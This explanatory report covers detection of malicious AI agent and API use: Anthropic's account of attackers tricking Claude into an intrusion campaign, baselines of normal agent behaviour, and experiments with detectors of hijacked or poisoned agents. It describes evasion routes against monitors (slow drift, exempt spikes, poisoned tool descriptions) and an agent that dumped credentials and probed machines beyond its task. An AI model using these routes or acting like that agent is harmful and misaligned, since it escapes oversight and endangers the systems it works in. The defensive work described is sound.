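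Anthropic says it noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days working out the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying affected organisations. The attackers had divided the work into small technical tasks and told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security company doing defensive tests. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to attack its systems, could send many of the same prompts. The requests were more revealing when viewed together, because they covered a whole intrusion, from reconnaissance to data theft, and came faster than people could have typed them.

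Anthropic first announced that the agent had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. Many ordinary coding agents also make several requests per second when they run tasks in parallel, so a hunter can tell from this speed that software is sending the requests, but not what the software is for.

Outside experts criticised the evidence. Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender told the BBC that the report made bold claims without threat intelligence that others could verify. The report contained none of the addresses, domains or file fingerprints that companies usually publish after such an investigation, so other organisations couldn't search their own logs for the same attackers. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get a model to cooperate so reliably when other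 users run into refusals and errors. Anthropic's claim that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work is particularly hard to assess from outside. These objections apply less to the narrower claim that somebody used these accounts for intrusions, because Anthropic could check that against the prompts.

### Ranking the signals

Like the signs of tampering in a model repository, the signals below are listed from least to most likely to be harmless, and the order is a matter of judgement.

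| Signal | Who can see it | Likely harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| An identity turns off prompt logging, then calls models | Customer | An administrator is cutting storage costs and testing the result |
| A long-term key lists the models, requests access and calls several | Customer | A developer is trying out the service |
| An agent's server contacts a known callback domain | Customer | The company hired somebody to test its security |
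| Many accounts share payment details, timing and prompts | Provider | An agency or university manages them |
| One key calls many models in many regions | Both | An evaluation, or software that switches region when one is busy |
| Thousands of near-identical prompts ask for full reasoning | Provider, and customer if it logs prompts | A batch job or a research project |
| Validation errors rise | Customer | A bug in a new version of an application |
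| A key appears at a new address or with a new client | Both | A new server, a software update or a trip |
| Volume jumps | Both | A product launch, a load test or a new batch job |

A hunter can often explain a jump in volume by looking at how varied the requests are. After a product launch, an application usually sends more requests with the same template to the same model. A load test tends to repeat a few artificial prompts, and an engineer can confirm when it ran. A batch job works through similar items until its list ends. Resold stolen access produces more varied requests because many strangers are using it. In the May 2026 case, CrowdStrike saw requests of widely varying length for many models, and a wide range of errors. It also saw a separate stream of one-token or few-token requests, mostly to one large model in one region, which were probably automatic checks that the stolen service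 still worked.

Distillation is harder to distinguish from a batch job because both are repetitive. The customer knows what the job was for, but the provider has to ask the customer, who may lie, or look for other accounts doing the same thing.

Volume is last in the table but may need the quickest response. The idle prototype's charges grew by about $150 a minute, and at that rate a ten-hour delay in billing data would hide $90,000 in charges. Revoking a busy application's key will interrupt the service, so the team should first check whether a launch or a test explains the volume. If the key had been idle for months, the team can revoke it immediately and investigate afterwards.

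## How is a baseline of normal agent behaviour built?

An agent's baseline has to describe which tools it calls, in what order, and how much data it reads, whereas request volume may be enough for an API key. A team builds an agent's baseline in six steps: it chooses a unit, selects features, collects records from a clean period, fits a description of normal activity to them, sets a threshold for alerts, and updates the baseline as the agent changes.

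### Choosing the unit

The team first decides what to score and whose history to compare it with. A session is usually the best thing to score, because a single tool call seldom reveals much and a daily total can hide one bad session among hundreds of good ones. The history can belong to the agent, the user or the whole organisation.

| History | A question it can answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
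| Agent | Does the invoicing agent normally open payroll files? | A new agent has no history |
| User | Does this clerk normally start sessions at 3 a.m.? | People change jobs and habits |
| Organisation | Has any agent here written to this domain before? | Busy agents dominate the figures and hide quiet ones |

Baselines made for people or ordinary scripts fit agents badly. In *The Insider Threat That Doesn't Sleep*, Sharad warns that a team risks many false positives if it judges agents by human standards, and may miss real anomalies if it treats them as conventional automation. He works for Splunk, which sells behaviour analytics, and gives no measurements, but the warning makes sense because an agent works much faster than a person and varies its steps more than a script does.

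Baselines are also less reliable when a person and an agent share an account. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) points out that steady automated activity can become statistically normal even though no human could keep it up. If a clerk's agent runs all night under her account, her baseline soon includes activity at 4 a.m., and an intruder's script at that hour no longer stands out. Salesforce's *Forensic Behavioral Analysis* suggests sorting accounts into normal users, power users, administrators and integrations before setting alerts, and warns that accounts with two purposes add noise.

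### Selecting features

A feature is a number or category that the team computes from a session's records, such as the number of emails sent. Useful features depend on the agent's job. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* suggests tracking outbound email and retrievals across customers for a support agent, commits and commands for a coding agent, and queries and cross-table joins for a data analysis agent. One threshold for all three would work badly. A limit of 50 commands a session might flag a coding agent every day, yet it would miss a support agent that ran a single command, which would deserve attention.

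The order of tool calls is informative too, but it varies between normal sessions. In an example from *TraceAegis* (2025), a medical agent helping a patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort may consult orthopaedics and then psychiatry, or the reverse. A baseline that stored only whole sequences would flag whichever order it didn't contain. *TraceAegis* instead looks for short runs of calls that stay the same across normal sessions. Both sequences in the example begin with the same two calls, so a session that skipped them would be more suspicious than one that swapped the departments.

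### Collecting a clean period

*Behavioral Anomaly Detection for Agents* notes that no published study has established the best baseline length for different agents and workloads, so the two to four weeks that AWS recommends is a rule of thumb. The number of sessions matters as well as the number of days. In two weeks, an agent that runs 500 times a day produces 7,000 sessions, while one that runs once a night produces 14. Even 7,000 sessions may leave out ordinary work, such as the rise in data activity that Salesforce expects at the end of every quarter. A four-week baseline that ends in mid-March contains no quarter end.

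The team also has to check that the period is clean, which an absence of alerts doesn't establish. Some bad behaviour involves no attacker. Deployment findings published by MLSys, a conference on machine-learning systems, describe an agent that failed to log in because a certificate had expired. It should have asked the user to log in again. Instead, it dumped credentials, set off security alerts, found SSH keys (which give access to other machines) and explored development environments. If the baseline included several such sessions, a search for credentials would count as normal.

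Before fitting the baseline, a hunter should search the learning period for known signs of trouble and set suspicious sessions aside. Removing everything unusual would make the baseline too narrow, and it would flag every uncommon but legitimate task.

### Fitting amounts

Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent reads an average of 40 records a session with a standard deviation of 12. The standard deviation measures how far sessions typically fall from the average. A session's z-score is its distance from the average in standard deviations, so a session that reads 100 records scores:

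z = (100 − 40) / 12 = 5

If the counts followed a bell curve, about 1 session in 3.5 million would score 5 or more. At 10,000 sessions a month, that would be one every 29 years. But counts of records are usually skewed. They can't fall below zero, and they can rise a long way when a customer has a large account. If the logarithms of the counts follow a bell curve, with the same average of 40 and standard deviation of 12 for the counts themselves, a session of 100 scores only about 3.3. About 1 harmless session in 1,800 would be at least that large, which is five or six a month. An analyst who relied on the first calculation would treat every one of them as a near-certain attack. (Zero has no logarithm, so teams often add 1 to every count first.)

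A few extreme sessions in the learning period cause the opposite error. Suppose ten past sessions read 30, 34, 36, 38, 40, 42, 44, 46, 50 and 640 records. The one large session raises the average to 100 and the standard deviation to about 190, so a new session of 100 records scores 0. The median, or middle value, is 41 and barely depends on the large session. To measure the spread in a similar way, the team takes each session's distance from the median and finds the median of those distances, which is 5. Multiplying by 1.4826 makes this comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve:

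score = (100 − 41) / (1.4826 × 5) ≈ 8

The median method has a cost. If the session of 640 was a legitimate monthly export, the method will flag next month's export too.

Either method can fail on very regular agents. Salesforce published sample code that computes z-scores from the rows each account reads per day. In its fictitious example, an employee who normally reads 99 rows a day, with a standard deviation of 36.44, reads 4,151 and scores about 111, a jump almost any method would flag. But the code gives a score of 0 to any account whose standard deviation is 0, however much it reads. An integration that read exactly 500 rows every day could therefore read 50,000 without triggering this check. The median method also fails when more than half the sessions have exactly the same count, because the spread is then 0. A team can fix both problems by setting a minimum spread, such as 5% of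 the usual amount.

### Fitting sequences

Tool calls are categories rather than amounts, so the team estimates how likely each call is after the one before it. In a second invented example, an agent's records contain 1,000 calls that came immediately after read_file. They use 10 known tools and never send_email. A simple proportion would give send_email a probability of zero, as if it could never happen. Add-one smoothing avoids this by adding 1 to every tool's count:

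P(send_email after read_file) = (0 + 1) / (1,000 + 10) ≈ 1 in 1,010

The formula gives any one unseen tool the same probability. Strictly, send_email is an eleventh tool, and including it gives 1 in 1,011, which makes no practical difference. Analysts often express such a probability as surprise, measured in bits:

surprise = log₂(1,010) ≈ 10 bits

A call that happens half the time has a surprise of 1 bit, and each further bit halves the probability.

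The score depends heavily on how many calls have been recorded. After 20 calls, an unseen tool would have a probability of 1 in 30, which gives a score of about 5 bits. A new agent's baseline therefore can't separate a dangerous new call from an ordinary one. An email can also be normal even if none appeared in the previous 1,000 calls. If 0.3% of calls after read_file were legitimate emails, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 1,000 such calls. An agent that reads 5,000 files a month could then produce about 15 harmless alerts.

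A rare call isn't necessarily harmful. The method gives the same 10 bits to a tool that sends email and one that tells the time if the records contain neither, so the team has to judge separately what each tool could do. The check is also easy to get around because it looks only at the previous call. If the agent reads a file, summarises it and then sends an email, each pair of neighbouring calls may be common. A feature such as "sent email after opening a sensitive file" would catch this because it covers the whole session.

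### Setting the threshold and updating

Theoretical probabilities are unreliable for skewed data, so setting the threshold from real sessions works better. The team keeps some harmless sessions out of the fitting, scores them, and counts how many exceed each possible threshold. If an agent runs 10,000 sessions a month and analysts can investigate 10 alerts in that time, about 0.1% of scores should exceed the threshold. This controls the analysts' workload but not recall, because an attacker's session can score below the threshold.

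AWS advises matching the response to the type of anomaly. A slow response can trigger an automated investigation, an unusual choice of tool can go to a person for review, and anything relevant to security should be escalated immediately. Otherwise, performance problems fill a single queue and analysts start to ignore it.

According to AWS, a baseline frozen at deployment will eventually flag every day as anomalous, because normal behaviour changes. AWS recommends updating the baseline weekly for agents under active development and monthly or less often for stable ones, with new sessions replacing the oldest each time.

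### Declared and learned baselines

A team can build a baseline by declaring what an agent may do, instead of learning it from what the agent does. For example, the invoicing agent may call read_file, lookup_customer and send_email, and may email only addresses in the customer register. A declared baseline works from the first session and needs no statistics, and an analyst can explain a violation in one sentence.

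The same list can block a call as well as report it. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* recommends refusing every tool call that the rules don't explicitly allow, and notes that this works even while the behavioural baseline is still being built. Salesforce also recommends fixed rules for blocking known patterns in real time, because some of its statistical anomaly reports take hours to complete.

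Declarations work best for agents with narrow jobs. They help much less with a coding agent that is allowed to run shell commands, because that one permission covers nearly everything an intruder would want to do. They can also fail to catch misuse of a permitted tool. If the invoicing agent sends the whole ledger to a registered customer, it has used an allowed tool and an allowed address, but a learned baseline could flag the attachment because it is 200 times the usual size.

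Learned baselines suit agents that have many permissions and behave consistently. They can also improve the declarations. For example, if an agent hasn't used one of its permitted tools in three months, the team can ask the agent's owner whether it still needs that permission.

*MCPShield* (2026) combines the two approaches for tools that agents reach through MCP. It gives a language model a summary of a tool's earlier and recent behaviour and asks for a drift score from 1 to 5. The prompt tells the model that new domains and changes in the number of tools can be harmless, and that only behaviour that conflicts with the tool's description or has risky side effects should receive a high score. This avoids an alert at every update, but an attacker who controls a tool can write its description to cover the harmful behaviour. The defence then depends on the language model detecting the side effects.

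### Salesforce's Agentforce system

In the conference talk *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts* (San Francisco, 4 March 2026), Rittinghouse and Huang (2026) described how Salesforce monitors Agentforce, a platform on which its customers build their own agents. According to a third-party summary of the transcript, which has the same title, the platform handles about 1.8 million prompts a day and has more than 12,000 active agents, and Salesforce's monitoring team covers 55,000 customer organisations.

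The agents all differ, so no single declared list could describe them. Salesforce also can't inspect the prompts, because they are customers' data. The team therefore relies on records of what each agent does, such as its tool calls and database queries. Its early logs didn't link users to agents, so engineers had to add fields for this before the method could work.

The system compares each session with past behaviour at three levels: the user, the agent and the organisation. It measures how many standard deviations the session is from the baseline at each level and combines the results to assign a priority. The speakers said that agent baselines gave far fewer false positives than user baselines alone, because an agent's logic is more constrained than a person's behaviour. The summary contains no figures for this comparison.

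Most of the features describe access to data. They include how many database calls the agent makes in a session, what proportion of the data it reads, how rarely agents access the fields it opens, and whether those fields hold personal information. An agent that normally opens one customer's record would stand out if it read the whole customer table or opened a field of identity numbers for the first time.

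The team abandoned a score for the complexity of each query. It had expected thieves to write complicated queries, but the agents write the queries themselves, so the score mostly reflected how a customer had designed the agent. Simple counts of calls and of access to sensitive data worked better. Other uses of query text may still help. *When AI Agents Go Rogue* (Huang, 2026), a talk given two months later, lists query keywords among more than 30 features in a proof of concept. The team also stopped joining several metadata tables to compute its features, which cut the model's retraining time to a third of what it had been.

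Alerts on a new agent are unreliable for about the first 14 days, and the speakers advised teams to write this warm-up period into their procedures. Analysts who aren't told this may stop trusting the system. The average active agent handles about 150 prompts a day, or 2,100 in two weeks, but a quiet one may handle far fewer. An intruder could also exploit the warm-up by launching a new agent in the victim's environment, because the team may discount the alerts it triggers. Declared limits are therefore especially useful during those two weeks.

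The system was still a pilot at the time of the talk. It computed baselines overnight and scored sessions in batches, so it detected anomalies 12 to 24 hours after they happened. That is soon enough to start an investigation but too late to stop a ten-minute theft. Salesforce planned to score sessions while they run and eventually to stop extreme ones automatically, but only after a test in which its own staff attack the system.

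The team chose a simple measure of distance over a more complex model that might have been more accurate. A second agent explains each alert in plain language, and it can do this faithfully only if the calculation is simple.

The result was fewer than 30 alerts a day. That number is partly a choice, because the speakers recommended tuning the detection until it produces the desired number of alerts. Judging the result requires knowing how many alerts were correct, and the team was still setting up a process to record that.

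Microsoft also keeps baselines for agents in Entra, its identity service. Entra flags an agent that opens resources it doesn't usually access or signs in more often than usual. All of Entra's risk detections for agents run offline, after the event, which is also the main limitation of the Agentforce pilot.

### Whether three deviations are better evidence than one

Three levels are used because they can filter out each other's false alarms. *Behavioral Anomaly Detection for Agents* calls a deviation at all three "statistically near-impossible by chance", which would follow if the levels were independent. If each level independently flagged 1 in 1,000 harmless sessions, all three would flag the same harmless session once in a billion sessions. A platform with a million sessions a day would see this about once every three years.

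But the three scores come from the same session. If a clerk asks the invoicing agent to export every customer for an audit, the session is large for her, for the agent and possibly for the company. Suppose that half the harmless sessions flagged at the user level are also flagged at the agent level, and half of those at the organisation level. The combined rate is then 1/1,000 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1 in 4,000, and the same platform would flag 250 harmless sessions a day. These figures are invented, but they show how much the result depends on whether the scores are independent.

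The histories can also overlap. If each agent belongs to one organisation, Salesforce's figures imply that fewer than a quarter of the 55,000 organisations have an active agent on a given day, and many of those may have only one. Where one employee uses a company's only agent, all three baselines come from the same sessions, so the same deviation is counted three times.

Salesforce's guide to log analysis addresses the same problem for a person's account. In its example, a fictitious employee triggers four alerts in one afternoon by reading too many rows, opening broader lists, making rapid requests and viewing a new type of record. Salesforce recommends merging alerts that represent the same anomaly and suggests giving them a single risk score, for example with a weighted sum.

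A team can count how often all three levels flagged the same session during an ordinary month, without assuming anything about whether the levels are independent. Even a combination too rare to be chance may have a harmless cause, such as an audit or the end of a quarter. The three levels are still useful, partly because their disagreements help an analyst. A session that is unusual for the user but normal for the agent may come from an employee with a new role. If the session is unusual for the agent but normal for the user, the analyst can check whether the user has started giving the agent work they used to do themselves.

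### Changes to the agent

Baselines most often fail because somebody changed the agent. AWS lists model updates, revised prompt templates, and new tools and data sources among the changes that can alter an agent's behaviour. A new model might call the search tool three times where the old one called it once, which would make every session look anomalous.

The team labels each baseline with the versions of the model, prompt and tool list that produced it, and compares a session only with the matching baseline. When any of these changes, the team starts a new baseline. It can shorten the warm-up by running the updated agent on a few hundred past tasks in a test environment. It should also confirm that someone approved the change, because otherwise an intruder who edits the prompt would automatically get a new baseline in which the altered behaviour counts as normal.

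### Rare legitimate tasks

Some legitimate tasks are too rare to appear in an agent's own history. Comparing the agent with a peer group, a set of agents that do the same kind of job, helps identify them. If eleven regional invoicing agents all read ten times their usual number of records on 30 June, the likely reason is the end of the quarter. A spike in only one of them deserves a closer look.

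Teams can choose peers by role or let software find them. Huang's proof of concept used k-means clustering, which sorts agents into a chosen number of groups by the similarity of their features. An agent far from the centre of its group stands out. Peer comparison fails when the same attack affects the whole group, as when all eleven agents read one poisoned document. Salesforce suggests an allowlist for predictable spikes from integrations, but an intruder who knows the schedule can avoid detection by stealing data during an exempt spike.

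### Hostile activity in the learning period

If an attack is already under way when learning starts, the baseline will include it as normal behaviour. Using the median helps as long as hostile sessions are a minority, as in the example with 640 records. It fails if most sessions are hostile, which could happen if someone altered the agent before its first day. Comparing the agent with its peers and its declared limits is better protection in that case because neither depends on the agent's own history.

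Contamination can also happen later, when analysts mark alerts as harmless. When Microsoft flags an agent, an analyst can choose "Confirm safe", which tells the system to avoid flagging similar activity, or "Dismiss risk", which closes the case but lets the system flag such activity again. If an analyst wrongly confirms an attack as safe, the system may therefore not flag the next similar attack. When a team discovers an intrusion, it should remove the hostile sessions from the records and refit the baseline.

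### Slow drift

An attacker can exploit rolling updates by changing an agent's behaviour slowly. Suppose an agent normally reads 40 records a session, and an intruder makes it read 10% more each week. The first increase is only 4 records, a third of a standard deviation. If the baseline moves up each week and its spread grows in proportion, every later increase is also a third of a standard deviation. After 26 weeks, the agent reads about 477 records a session without ever getting a high score.

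The team can solve this with a fixed reference period, keeping the original baseline alongside the rolling one and comparing each week with both. Against the original average of 40 and standard deviation of 12, the agent's sessions would first score above 5 in the tenth week. The rolling baseline is still better at detecting sudden changes once legitimate growth has made the original figures outdated.

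The fixed reference will also raise alarms over legitimate growth, such as a doubling in a company's customers. A person should then find the cause in the sales figures or deployment history before approving a new reference period. Replacing the reference automatically would turn it into another rolling baseline.

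## How well do detectors of abnormal tool use perform in experiments?

Researchers stage the attacks and label every session, so they can measure a detector's recall, which a company watching its own agents cannot do. Most of the detectors they test give each session a score.

Researchers often summarise these scores with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked session scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so a detector with a high AUROC can still raise too many alerts if its threshold is set too low.

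Detectors differ mainly in what they inspect. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) distinguishes between detectors that read a trace's content and those that use signals derived from the trace. The table uses finer categories.

| What the detector inspects | A sign it might pick up | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The order of tool calls | An agent writes its test report before running the test | Tool names in sequence |
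| The content of arguments and responses | A file path that belongs to another department | The full text of each call |
| The model's internal attention | A tool the agent never called strongly influenced the call it made | Access to the model's internals |
| The whole trace, read by another model | An email that does nothing for the user's request | The trace, usually the request, and a second model |

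### Content against metadata

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) compared metadata with content for detecting attacks in the same sessions. The main dataset, RAS-Eval, has 80 tasks involving calendars, alarms, files, databases and web searches. Eight language models performed the tasks normally, producing 605 harmless sessions. The 3,797 attacked sessions all came from one model, glm-4-flash. In 82% of them, the attack altered both the arguments the agent sent to its tools and the responses it received. In the rest, the attack altered only one of these.

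Zavrak turned each session into a graph that linked consecutive tool calls and calls that passed data to each other. A neural network called GraphSAGE then classified each graph. With only metadata (the tool's name, a hash of the arguments and the length of the response), its AUROC was 0.640. With embeddings of the arguments and responses instead, its AUROC rose to 0.917, with a recall of 76.9% and a false positive rate of 10.7%. Another table in the paper lists the 0.640 under a different network, GAT, which scored 0.891 with the embeddings. The embeddings raised AUROC by at least 0.25 whichever network the 0.640 belongs to.

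Simpler classifiers did even better. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, reached an AUROC of 0.975, with a recall of 92.7% and a false positive rate of 7.1%. It used embeddings pooled over each session, which contain no information about the order of the calls. A random forest, another method based on decision trees, had almost the same AUROC (0.974) and a higher recall (96.6%), but its false positive rate was 19.1%. Detectors with nearly equal AUROCs can therefore give analysts very different numbers of false alarms to review.

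Recall also depended heavily on what the attacker changed.

| What the attack altered | Test sessions | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments and responses | 527 | 86.9% |
| Responses only | 77 | 81.8% |
| Arguments only | 57 | 36.8% |

These figures come from a single run of GraphSAGE, and the last row covers only 57 sessions, of which it detected 21. The weakness is still plausible, because replacing one file path with another barely changes an embedding. It is also worrying, because one altered argument can be enough to make an agent open the payroll file instead of the price list.

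A second dataset, ATBench, proved harder. Its 502 harmless and 497 attacked sessions typically contain two or three tool calls. The best AUROC was 0.784, from a random forest that found 61.3% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 21.1% of the harmless sessions. Zavrak attributes the weaker result to the short sessions and subtler attacks. A third test pooled several sources and gave an AUROC of 0.986, but one source supplied only harmless sessions, so the classifier may have partly learned to recognise that source.

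The main result may have a similar flaw. Because every attack in RAS-Eval targeted glm-4-flash, a classifier could have learned something about that model's style. Zavrak checked that metadata couldn't identify the model, but couldn't rule out that content could.

These classifiers also learned from labelled attacks, whereas a baseline describes only normal activity. Zavrak tried training a network on harmless sessions before training it on labelled ones, but this gave no reliable benefit. Without this first step, a network reached an AUROC of 0.944 with all the labels and 0.800 with 10% of them. Even that 10% amounted to a few hundred sessions, most of them attacks, and few companies will have confirmed as many attacks on their own agents.

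### When training and test share tasks

Zavrak's RAS-Eval results come from tasks that the classifier had not seen in training. When Zavrak instead split the sessions at random, so that the same tasks appeared in both training and test data, the AUROC rose from 0.640 to 0.898 for metadata and from 0.891 to 0.992 for content.

The cause is task leakage. Suppose most training sessions for an alarm-setting task were attacks. The classifier could learn to associate the alarm tool with attacks and correctly classify test sessions for the same task without learning how attacks work. A company's agents may repeat the same tasks every day, but an attacker could target tasks that weren't attacked in the training data.

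The effect varies between datasets. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, found that a detector that counted how often an agent called each tool performed almost the same with shared tasks (AUROC 0.777) as with new ones (0.788). In their dataset, all tasks in the same area of work used the same set of tools, so it was harder to infer the task from the tools.

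### Why Salesforce may not need the prompts

The poor result for metadata does not necessarily conflict with Salesforce's decision to monitor agents without reading prompts, because Salesforce's features describe which data an agent opened and how much it read, and Zavrak's metadata do not. The hash converts the arguments into a number below 10,000, so two nearly identical file paths get unrelated numbers. The response length is capped at 10,000 characters, so a response of 12,000 characters looks the same as one of 12 million.

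If an attacker made an invoicing agent read the whole customer table, the change would stand out in Salesforce's features, but Zavrak's metadata would show only the usual tool, a different hash and perhaps a longer response. If the attacker only swapped one customer's number for another's, the agent would open the same fields and read the same amount, so neither set of features would be likely to reveal it. Most attacks in RAS-Eval are closer to the swap, because they change content rather than the choice of tools.

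Zavrak's result therefore doesn't show that monitoring without prompts fails, but Salesforce hasn't published a recall figure as evidence that it works. A team that can't read prompts should at least log which fields an agent opens and how many rows it reads.

### Learning the normal order of calls

*TraceAegis*, from researchers at the National University of Singapore and the Chinese company Ant Group, comes closer to a true baseline because it learns from normal traces. It assigns each tool a level according to how early agents call it, and tools that agents can call in either order share a level. In its clinic example, the two tools that interpret symptoms are on the first two levels, and the tools for medical departments are all on the third.

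The method then cuts each trace into units that run from the top level to the bottom. A patient's referral to orthopaedics and psychiatry becomes two units, one for each department, so a new combination of familiar departments doesn't count as an anomaly. Next, a language model summarises similar units as rules. If one patient went to orthopaedics with knee pain and another with arm pain, the rule accepts either symptom as a reason for that referral.

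A new trace has to pass two checks. Its units must have occurred before, and their content must satisfy the rules. If an agent sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department, the trace passes the first check but fails the second. New traces can add relationships between tools but never remove old ones, so an attacked trace in the learning data could make its order of calls permanently acceptable.

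The researchers tested the method on a clinic agent and a purchasing agent for a car manufacturer. Each scenario had 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal traces. Half the abnormal traces had steps in an unfamiliar order, and the rest had a familiar order but the wrong content. The researchers reported precision instead of false positive rates. The false positive rates below follow from their figures if each test used equal numbers of normal and abnormal traces, which fits the accuracy they reported.

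| Language model used | Clinic recall | Clinic false positive rate | Purchasing recall | Purchasing false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 93% | 36% | 71% | 22% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 97% | 8% | 93% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 94% | 16% | 86% | 1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 97% | 9% | 93% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96% | 3% | 93% | 7% |

The rules helped, since DeepSeek-V3 found only 78% of the clinic anomalies without them. But the false positive rate on the same traces ranged from 3% to 36% depending on the language model, so a team that changes the model behind its detector needs to test the detector again.

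The levels mattered more than the rules. When the researchers removed the levels and kept GPT-OSS-120B, recall in the clinic fell to 58% and the false positive rate rose to 74%. Without the levels, the model had to write rules for whole traces, and it mixed up the conditions for several departments. Without the rules, recall was still 92%, with a false positive rate of 14%. Structure helped more here than in Zavrak's experiments, probably because both agents follow a fixed workflow and half the anomalies were designed to break it.

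The researchers also tried the method on an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities at a technology company. The company's testers planted 140 abnormal sequences, and the method found 132 of them (94%). In one sequence, a hidden instruction in a configuration file made the agent write its report before it had run the code it was reporting on. The 94% is a recall figure, so it doesn't measure how many normal runs would have caused false alarms.

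### Looking inside the model

A poisoned tool description can influence an agent that never calls the tool, so the trace may contain only calls to trusted tools. *MindGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looks for this influence in the model's attention weights, which determine how much each earlier word affects the next word the model writes.

For each tool call, MindGuard adds up the squared attention weights between the words of the call and each part of the prompt. Squaring stops many tiny weights from adding up to a large one. It also discards words that attract attention regardless of their meaning. It then calculates a ratio for every tool the agent didn't call:

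ratio = w(uncalled tool) / (w(user's request) + w(called tool))

Here w is the total for that part of the prompt. To illustrate with invented weights, suppose a user asks for a new folder, but a poisoned tool description makes the agent read a private key with its file-reading tool. If the poisoned tool has a weight of 0.45, the request 0.25 and the file-reading tool 0.30, the ratio is 0.82. In a normal call, an uncalled tool might have a weight of 0.03 and the other two 0.97 together, so the ratio is about 0.03. A ratio above the threshold raises an alert and identifies the responsible tool.

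Wang and colleagues tested MindGuard on five open models in seven configurations. Its average precision, which averages precision over the range of detection thresholds, was 94% to 99% when the harmless prompts contained no poisoned descriptions and 82% to 98% when they contained one that the model had ignored. When MindGuard detected an attack, it identified the right tool in at least 95% of cases. Average precision isn't directly comparable between models because it tends to rise with the share of poisoned calls, which in the harder test was about 8% for one model and 77% for another.

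Most hunters could not use MindGuard because it needs the model's attention weights. A company that uses a model through a commercial API can't see these weights, and ordinary traces don't record them. An investigator with an open model would have to run it again on the same prompt to get them. Wang and colleagues mainly intend MindGuard for companies that provide models.

### Asking another model to read the trace

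A second language model can judge a trace without a list of permitted sequences. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to find mistakes, including using the wrong tool, looping pointlessly, and continuing after a task was finished or had become impossible. None of these mistakes involved an attacker, but an agent that continues without good reason resembles one that exceeds its assignment.

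Researchers took 31,742 good traces, changed one step in each, and had a language model continue from there. The trained detector had a recall of 82.5%, compared with 69.0% for the same model before training. It correctly located and described the mistake in 53.75% of cases, up from 5.5%. A model twice the size did no better. On a type of task left out of the training data, the detector recognised faulty traces almost as well as before, but it located the mistake in only 38% of cases. An analyst could use such a detector to choose which traces to read, but should not rely on it to find the harmful step.

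This approach performed badly in *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (Del Rosario, 2025). Del Rosario trained a security model with 8 billion parameters on 80,851 examples, including 35,026 synthetic traces in OpenTelemetry's format. The model answered 74% of multiple-choice questions about security correctly, but when tested on 30 traces, it labelled 10 of the 15 harmless ones as malicious, a false positive rate of 66.7%. It labelled an ordinary emailed report "data exfiltration" and a routine software release "privilege escalation".

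With only 15 harmless traces, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 85%. The model labelled the other five harmless traces "suspicious", along with the six malicious traces it missed, so it didn't call any trace benign. A team that investigated both labels would have had to read every trace.

Del Rosario blames the training data, about 90% of which concerned attacks. He added examples and instructions explaining that most business workflows are harmless, but the results didn't change. Zavrak's review lists this detector under XGBoost and random forests, but the false positive rate is for the fine-tuned language model, so it isn't evidence against those simpler methods.

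SentinelAgent (He, Wu, Zhai and Sun, 2025) uses a language model to oversee a graph of the interactions between several agents. According to the review by Abbasi and colleagues, its evaluation was only qualitative, so there is no recall or false positive rate to compare with those of the other detectors.

### Unfamiliar tools and unfamiliar data

Companies keep adding tools to their agents, but many experiments test detectors only on tools that appeared in the training data. Abbasi and colleagues compared performance on known and new tools using AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 synthetic sessions with 103 tools. They trained several detectors, then hid the tool names at test time to simulate new tools. The behaviour features in the table include the number of calls and the length of the responses.

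| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known | False positive rate, all known | False positive rate, none known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28% | 28% |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19% | 66% |
| Behaviour and call sequence | 0.936 | 0.674 | 5% | 74% |
| The same, with some names hidden in training | 0.943 | 0.794 | 5–7% | 5–7% |

The sequence detector trained with all tool names visible beat both simpler detectors when every tool was known, but did worse than both when none were. It was already worse than the simplest detector when about half the calls used unknown tools. The last row shows a simple remedy. The researchers replaced 20% of the tool names with "unknown" during training, so the detector learned to work without them. A similar test on another dataset did not consistently reproduce the change in ranking between the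 two simpler detectors, so the exact crossover may be specific to AgentDrift.

Detectors trained on AgentDrift failed more seriously when the researchers tested them on different data, from AgentDojo. The test used recordings of five commercial models, with 392 harmless and 2,294 compromised sessions. The AUROCs were between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than guessing. One detector that read the full text scored 0.999 on AgentDrift but 0.520 on AgentDojo.

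That detector had learned the wording each dataset's creators used. In AgentDrift's training data, "2026" appeared in 74% of harmless sessions but only 5% of attacked ones. In AgentDojo, five fixed phrases appeared in 99.6% of compromised sessions and in no harmless ones. A detector could get a nearly perfect score by searching for those phrases, but a real attacker has no reason to use them. Zavrak's high scores for content may have a similar explanation, although Abbasi and colleagues didn't test RAS-Eval.

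AlignmentCheck, a prompt published by Meta, needed no training on either dataset and did transfer. With this prompt, a language model judges whether an agent's latest action pursues a goal that the user didn't set. The model sees the user's request and the agent's actions but not the tools' responses, so it never reads text planted in those responses. AlignmentCheck's AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.930 with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Meta had previously evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo, which may have made these results too favourable.

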